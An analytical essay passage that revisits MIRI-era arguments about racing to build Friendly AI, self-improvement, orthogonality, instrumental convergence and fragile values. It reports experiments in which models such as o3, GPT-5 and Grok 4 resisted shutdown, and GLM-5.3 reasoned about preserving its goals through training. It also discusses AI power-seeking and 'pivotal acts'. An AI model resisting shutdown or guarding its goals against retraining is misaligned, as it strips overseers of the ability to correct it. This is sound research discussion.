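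Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued the other side in a reply he described as about three-quarters his honest opinion. He thought most of the faults on the list were real but would belong to any project that builds superintelligence. An international laboratory would also have to rely on disputed philosophy and would also miss hidden problems, and its leaders could end up with enormous power. If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, he argued, we should look for the least bad plan, which requires comparing plans rather than listing the faults of one. He was also sceptical of the alternative of having more geniuses, because the ones we already have have on the whole done more to advance AI than to make it safe, and more of them would probably speed up both.

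Byrnes answers the charge of inspiring competitors by distinguishing between trying to build Friendly AI and talking about superintelligence in public. Wei Dai's example is Shane Legg, who came across the idea of human-level AI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky and co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. The talk and the introduction did not require MIRI to try to build an AI, and DeepMind took a very different technical direction. Byrnes's answer is good, but it also creates a difficulty for advocates of delay, who cannot win support for a pause without telling the world how powerful AI could become.

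The rest of Byrnes's reply depends on his belief that superintelligence needs new ideas and not much computing power. If he is right, nobody can stop it for long. If it needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, governments can count and inspect them, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes. So far the most capable systems have needed a great deal of computing power, but that could change. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) quotes a warning from AI 2040, a project that proposes an international slowdown, that a new design that used computing power a thousand times more efficiently would make secret projects much more dangerous. The same essay points out that a voluntary pause by a few responsible companies would not have stopped the others from advancing. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a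 widely used index of capabilities, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3.

Some of the discussion was about whether MIRI had ever meant to build the AI itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had spent hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. As he understood it, their plan was to make technical progress, build a public research field and help important decision-makers think clearly. Wei Dai had originally described MIRI as building an AI "to take over the world", but changed this to "world-altering" after Habryka objected. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, remembered discussions of "pivotal acts", meaning single actions large enough to end the danger from other projects. One example was using an AI to melt all the world's advanced computer chips. She found it unclear how far MIRI expected to carry out such an act itself.

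The evidence from 2013 lies between these accounts. Muehlhauser wrote that year that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. The two had just agreed on a compromise for MIRI's bylaws, which listed building such an AI, "as necessary", after research, raising awareness and giving advice. In the October conversation, Yudkowsky said that the work "doesn't, necessarily, have to be in MIRI's basement". So there was a real possibility that MIRI would build the AI, and Yudkowsky probably expected it to, but the organisation as a whole had not settled on that plan. Wei Dai's objections about power and hidden flaws apply to any small team that switched on such an AI, whether or not the team worked for MIRI.

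Ngo defended the plan on different grounds in the 2026 discussion of his retrospective, telling Wei Dai it was crucial that MIRI had the kind of plan that "failed gracefully". Its first step was to understand the theory, and when that didn't work, MIRI had nothing dangerous to switch on. By contrast, a project that begins by training ever larger models can do harm even if the people running it understand nothing. Wei Dai regards the harmless outcome as luck. He thinks MIRI's ideas fell so far short that nobody was tempted to use them, and that if they had almost worked, MIRI might well have destroyed the world. Both can be right, because a plan that starts with theory is safe when the theory visibly fails and most dangerous when the theory looks finished but contains a mistake.

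### How fast AI improves itself

Yudkowsky's case against both alternatives is strongest if an AI's gains in ability come faster and faster. A simple model shows what that requires. Let *I* be an AI's ability to do AI research, and suppose it grows at the rate

*dI/dt = cIᵃ*

The left side is the speed at which ability rises. The constant *c* covers everything outside the loop, such as chips, money and human researchers. The exponent *a* describes how strongly present ability speeds up further progress, after allowing for any added difficulty in finding the remaining improvements. In this model, each doubling of ability takes 2¹⁻ᵃ times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

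| *a* | Each doubling takes | Time to become about 1,000 times as able |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.4 times as long as the last | 75 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 10 years |
| 2 | half as long as the last | just under 2 years |

If *a* is below one, an AI can go on improving itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At exactly one, growth is exponential. Above one, each doubling takes less time than the last, and ability becomes infinite at a definite date, which in the last row is two years after the start. Nothing real becomes infinite, so in that case the model must break down somewhere, but we can't tell where from the model itself. The intelligence explosion thesis therefore requires a high ceiling on ability as well as rapid growth, because rapid growth that soon runs out of improvements would not produce a superintelligence. It does not strictly require *a* above one,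 since exponential growth could outrun any human response if *c* were large enough.

In the October 2013 conversation, Steinhardt and Yudkowsky disagreed about how early such a loop would matter. According to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt thought that AI below human level would not have a huge impact on the development of later AI. Yudkowsky expected people and AI to build a very powerful AI together, with the AI doing part of the work on itself.

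By early 2026 there were signs that Steinhardt had been too sceptical. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, capabilities are still improving exponentially, as shown by company revenue and by a graph of how long a task AI can complete, made by METR, a group that tests AI systems. The author also sees a possible recent upward bend in the curve, and links it to developers starting to use AI to speed up AI development.

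The model gives steady exponential growth when *a* is one and an upward bend when *a* is higher. But the observed bend is slight, visible only "if you squint", and more money, more chips or better ideas from people could produce it by raising *c*, without any feedback from AI. Showing that *a* is above one would require doubling times to keep getting shorter while the supply of chips and people stayed roughly the same. Revenue and task length are also only indirect signs of an AI's ability to do research, and a curve that is still rising doesn't show where the ceiling is.

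A smooth curve does not rule out a sudden jump either. The AI 2040 project's warning about a far more efficient design, quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, applies here too. Under one of the plans AI 2040 compares, whichever leading project first discovered such a design would leap to superintelligence extremely fast. In the model, that would be an abrupt rise in *c*, which could happen whatever the value of *a*.

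The speed-up has come in large companies, after years in which AI was useful and people could study it. Those years gave researchers the chance to study AI that Karnofsky's strategy called for, and the companies are visible places for governments to inspect. Yudkowsky had worried that an intelligence explosion could start in a cruder system with little warning. He may still be right that the last part of the process will be too fast for anyone to react.

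### Whether AI can do the alignment research

If AI speeds up AI research in general, it might speed up alignment research too, as Karnofsky hoped. Ngo distrusts this route. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his list of four current strategies that he thinks are likely to repeat the field's past mistakes. One is alignment research that closely resembles work on capabilities, "especially building automated alignment researchers". An AI that can run experiments on making models safer can probably also run experiments on making them more capable, so the tool Karnofsky wanted to wait for could also leave less time to use it.

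In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai argues that people are far worse at making progress in philosophy than in technology, and that AI may be just as lopsided, or more so. He has come to think the same about strategy. AI might then give its developers new abilities faster than it helps them decide what to aim for, or whether to continue. He offers this as a possibility, and better tools may prove him wrong, but it is one reason he still wants to slow AI down, as he did twelve years earlier.

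Yudkowsky's distinction from 2013 suggests how such an imbalance could arise. Where results expose mistakes, an AI can try something, look at the result and try again. Much work on capabilities is like this, and so is alignment research on faults people can already measure. But nobody can test whether an idea would keep a much more capable AI safe until that AI exists, so until then someone has to judge the idea on its merits. Karnofsky wanted to leave that part of the problem until better tools came. The difficulty would remain even in a pause of ten years or more, because people would still have to check the research and keep worthless work from crowding out the rest.

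## Whether the claims about goals and values hold

Safety research matters most if capable AI is likely to end up with bad goals, and if those goals would lead to great damage. Yudkowsky expects both, mainly because of the four theses other than the intelligence explosion.

### Possible minds and likely ones

The orthogonality thesis is the easiest of the four to defend, because it claims so little. In the MIRI post, Yudkowsky writes only that the space of possible minds is "huge enough to contain agents with almost any set of preferences". The possibility of a paperclip maximiser doesn't make it likely that any company will train one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people for defending only this possibility and then arguing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely.

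The complaint partly applies to Yudkowsky's post. To explain the complexity of value, he imagines a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function", but training an AI system makes some goals much more likely than others. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from, and need those values to tell what is relevant in a situation. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. His argument gives a reason to expect training to produce certain kinds of minds, but it doesn't show that other kinds are impossible. Understanding human values also doesn't guarantee good aims, since a con artist needs to know what his victims care about too.

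In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon object to using the thesis to argue that AI is dangerous. They accept that superintelligent AI could escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, but they think "intelligence" means something different in each claim. In the first it means general intelligence, the whole range of human thinking taken further, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. A Go program has superhuman instrumental intelligence but is harmless because it evaluates nothing beyond the board.

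To become dangerous, the Go-playing program would have to notice that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think this could not also think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". People question their goals and sometimes change them, so a system that outdoes people at everything should be able to do the same.

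The mathematician Olle Häggström answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the AI could change its goal, but would rarely have a reason to. An agent needs a standard to compare two goals, and its standard is its present goal. As in Yudkowsky's version of the argument, a paperclip maximiser will usually keep its goal, because changing it would mean fewer paperclips. It would adopt a new goal, for the sake of paperclips, if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did and promised it a vast number of them if it did. On this account, instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims, because it makes the AI dangerous without giving it a reason to want something else.

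The reply works for an agent with one fixed final goal. Häggström concedes that it would fail if there were moral facts that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then feel bound to act on. He doubts that there are but does not rule it out, and he admits that his defence is slightly circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. Even if such moral facts exist, they might not keep people safe. For example, if morality required maximising pleasure, an AI that followed it might replace us with matter arranged to feel more pleasure.

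Häggström also mentions Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that AI goals might drift towards one of a limited number of stable points. Developers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, and would need to start an AI close to a good stable point. Häggström thinks people change their aims partly because they don't clearly know what their final goals are. If trained networks are like people in this respect, only experiments will show how their goals change.

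### From useful means to seizing power

The thesis about convergent instrumental goals also has a weak and a strong form. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that something can help an agent reach its goals without the agent pursuing it. An agent can also pursue power without permanently disempowering humanity, and the case for catastrophe requires AI that would go that far. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

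Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the most careful defence of the weaker claim. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. At each point it can choose from a set of lotteries (probability distributions over the outcomes), and it has more power when that set is larger. Tarsney assumes the agent maximises expected utility, and he represents ignorance of its goals by drawing its utilities at random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

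Tarsney proves that if one of the agent's two options leaves open every lottery that the other does and more, the agent is more likely to take it. If that option's lotteries extend beyond the other's in every direction, the agent takes it with probability 1. This supports the idea that survival is a convergent goal, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, while a surviving agent could normally get the same lottery by doing nothing.

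Real choices are seldom so simple, since most make some things possible and rule out others. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and always predict which one a random agent is more likely to prefer. His example has ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out a single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest.

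| What the agent wants | Chance of success if it rules one outcome out | Chance of success if it raises one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except one bad outcome | 1 | 11/12 |
| Only one good outcome | 1/9 | 1/4 |

We can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals, which is the knowledge the thesis was supposed to do without.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent in his model would seek such power unless doing so meant giving up too much or the agent could already expect to do very well. The thesis is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI that could actually take over, and may be of little use for predicting that of an AI surrounded by strong rivals. In Yudkowsky's argument, an AI gets its chance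 at such power from an intelligence explosion, so the two theses are less independent than they appear in his list.

Thorstad finds no good argument for the strong claim. Developers will almost certainly make AI that is misaligned to some degree, but an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is no threat to humanity. A catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about disempowering people. The usual examples of goals going wrong in training come from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then started collecting the keys. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said no and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because the model only had to give the right answer.

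He also criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that for most ways of assigning rewards to the states of a simple environment, the best policy avoids shutdown. Shutdown is a single state that leads to no others, while an agent that stays on can reach many states. If the rewards are shuffled at random, the highest reward will usually be in a state the agent can reach only by staying on.

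Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. By the same theorem, most agents choose Dreamland. Someone could reject this result because a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike. Counting states would then be a poor guide to what an agent will do, which would undermine the original argument about shutdown too.

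Thorstad has not shown that the strong claim is false. His bank example works because his other values outweigh the money. The complexity and fragility theses are about whether an AI would have such values and give them enough weight.

### How language models behave

Experiments give some support to the weaker claim. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses the test he considers the most comprehensive of whether models resist being turned off. In it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 found a way to continue between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave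 shutdown priority over everything else.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once they were told how to comply, so some of the resistance probably came from unclear instructions. Thorstad adds that nothing in the test would have caused serious harm, so we can learn little from it about shutdown in a catastrophe. Still, some of the models apparently resisted just because they had a task to finish, as Omohundro and Bostrom would have expected, even though nobody had told them to value their own survival.

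*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examines how such tendencies change during training. It studies OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released many intermediate versions. The developers first trained the model to imitate good answers, then to prefer the better of two answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. If training for reward produces convergent goals, those goals should appear in this last stage.

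The researchers gave 16 versions of the model the same 76 scenarios. In one scenario, an AI is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and the question is about steps people might not notice. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of convergent goals such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving people. The table gives the share of answers that scored at least 0.5.

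| Version of the model | Answers showing convergent goals |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final | 11.8% |

A larger model from the same family, tested only after imitation and at the end, went from 35.5% to 22.4%.

The exact percentages are uncertain. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of the answers on average, but on only 55% at the peak. The researchers also capped response length, so if later versions reasoned for longer, the cap may have cut off more of their answers before any plan appeared. More importantly, the model only described what it would do, and as Alparslan and colleagues point out, rewards for correct maths give it little reason to seek resources or protect itself. The result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning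 always makes a model more power-seeking, but it doesn't test the claim about capable agents with goals in the outside world.

The safety lab Apollo Research reported behaviour closer to what the theory predicts in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026). Apollo found that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Bostrom expected AIs to guard their goals against retraining, though a few such episodes are much less than an attempt to take power.

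### Knowing human values and acting on them

GPT-4o's answer about the tumours would have been hard to get from any program in 2013. Matthew Barnett, a LessWrong contributor, thought that progress of this kind should change MIRI's view of the problem. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) focused on what he called the value identification problem. To solve it, builders need a function that gives the value of any outcome, which they could in principle connect to a system that maximises it. He did not accuse MIRI of thinking that AI would fail to understand human values. He noted that an AI could understand them and still be no help with this problem, because it might lie or stay silent. But anyone could ask GPT-4 which outcomes were good and get an answer, and he thought its judgement was close to an average person's. Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting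 the problem to be hard was that human value is complex, and Barnett thought GPT-4 had weakened this reason.

Nate Soares replied that he did not see why it mattered that a model handled ethical dilemmas about as well as other tasks. It would matter if he had argued that getting an AI to understand ethics was a hard part of the problem, but he said he had not. For MIRI, the hard part was getting an AI to act on ethical values. Another reply was that the function has to be more accurate as the AI becomes more powerful. An average person's judgement may be good enough for ordinary plans, but not for a system that searches a vast range of outcomes for the one with the highest score.

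The wording of the 2013 post supports part of each position. Yudkowsky does not claim in it that an AI would misunderstand people, and indirect normativity depends on the AI understanding them, since it has to model how they make decisions. But he also writes that "you need a lot of work and cleverness to get the goal system right", and he warns against programmers giving an AI a grab-bag of good ideas. In 2013, a machine that could sensibly judge almost any outcome would have looked like real progress on the goal system.

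The complexity thesis itself survives. A language model that knows human values stores billions of numbers, and nobody has found a short program that does the same job. (This doesn't prove that no such program exists.) The models do weaken the step from "complex" to "hard to specify". Let *V* be human values and *W* a trained model's knowledge of the world. Write *K*(*V*) for the Kolmogorov complexity of *V*, and *K*(*V* | *W*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *V* when it can use *W*. Apart from a small correction,

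*K*(*V*) ≤ *K*(*W*) + *K*(*V* | *W*)

Yudkowsky's thesis is that the left side is large. But a developer who already has *W* needs to supply only the last term, which could be small if a few pages of English are enough to pick out the right values. Neither term measures whether the AI will act on those values.

Anthropic now relies on something like this. In January 2026 it published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The earlier version listed separate principles, while the new one explains why Claude should act in certain ways. No program in 2013 could have interpreted such explanations, but a language model can, and it can apply them to cases that the writers never considered. In that respect the constitution resembles indirect normativity, although its writers still choose many of the values themselves.

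The larger difference is that Yudkowsky's indirectly normative AI would work out what is right and do it, whereas Anthropic tells Claude to put safety, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, ahead of its other ethical aims during this phase of AI development. Anthropic says this is because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. It therefore does not assume that explaining good values to a model, or training it on the explanation, is enough to make the model hold them.

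### Missing values and slightly wrong ones

How much a remaining flaw matters depends on whether the fragility thesis holds. To see what the thesis requires, suppose an AI has ten units of resources to divide between two things people care about, *x* and *y*, and the true value of the result is ln *x* + ln *y*. The first small amount of each thing matters most, and the total value falls without limit as either amount approaches zero. The AI divides the units according to the weights it has learned.

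| Weights the AI gives *x* and *y* | Split | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, which is correct | 5 and 5 | 3.22 |
| 60% and 40% | 6 and 4 | 3.18 |
| 99% and 1% | 9.9 and 0.1 | −0.01 |
| *y* left out | 10 and 0 | minus infinity |

A small error in the weights does little harm. With weights of 60% and 40%, the loss stays at about 0.04 however many units the AI has, so more power does not make it worse. But leaving *y* out is disastrous. If the true value were instead *x* + *y*, every split would be worth 10 and ignoring *y* would do no harm, because more *x* would fully make up for it. Fragility therefore depends on whether the AI's goals omit something or only weight it slightly wrong, and on whether one good thing can replace another.

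Yudkowsky's examples are mostly about values that are missing or almost missing. The aliens in his post have a "much lower" setting for boredom, which is like the 99% row. His comparison with a phone number suggests the stronger claim that any mistake is fatal. The example doesn't support that claim, because value falls slowly at first and then steeply, with no threshold that separates success from failure.

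In their 2020 paper *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a person who cares about several features of the world that compete for limited resources, and a machine whose objective leaves some of them out. They prove that, under certain conditions, the machine makes the person's situation arbitrarily bad if it keeps optimising. It takes resources away from the omitted features, as the AI in the last row takes them from *y*. The harm is smaller if people can correct the objective as they go, or if something limits how far the machine can change those features.

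Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubted in 2022 that small errors in an AI's values would be catastrophic. People's values differ, possibly even after long reflection, and most of us don't think a future shaped by somebody else's values would be worthless. An AI's values might differ from ours by no more than that. She also pointed out that AI can learn from examples to generate realistic human faces, with essential features such as noses included, although nobody could write down everything that makes a face look right.

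That is a good reason to think that training can capture a complex target without dropping whole parts of it. But an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a system that searched for the image a face detector scored highest might well find something nobody would recognise as a face. A very capable AI that tried to maximise its learned model of human values would be searching in the same way.
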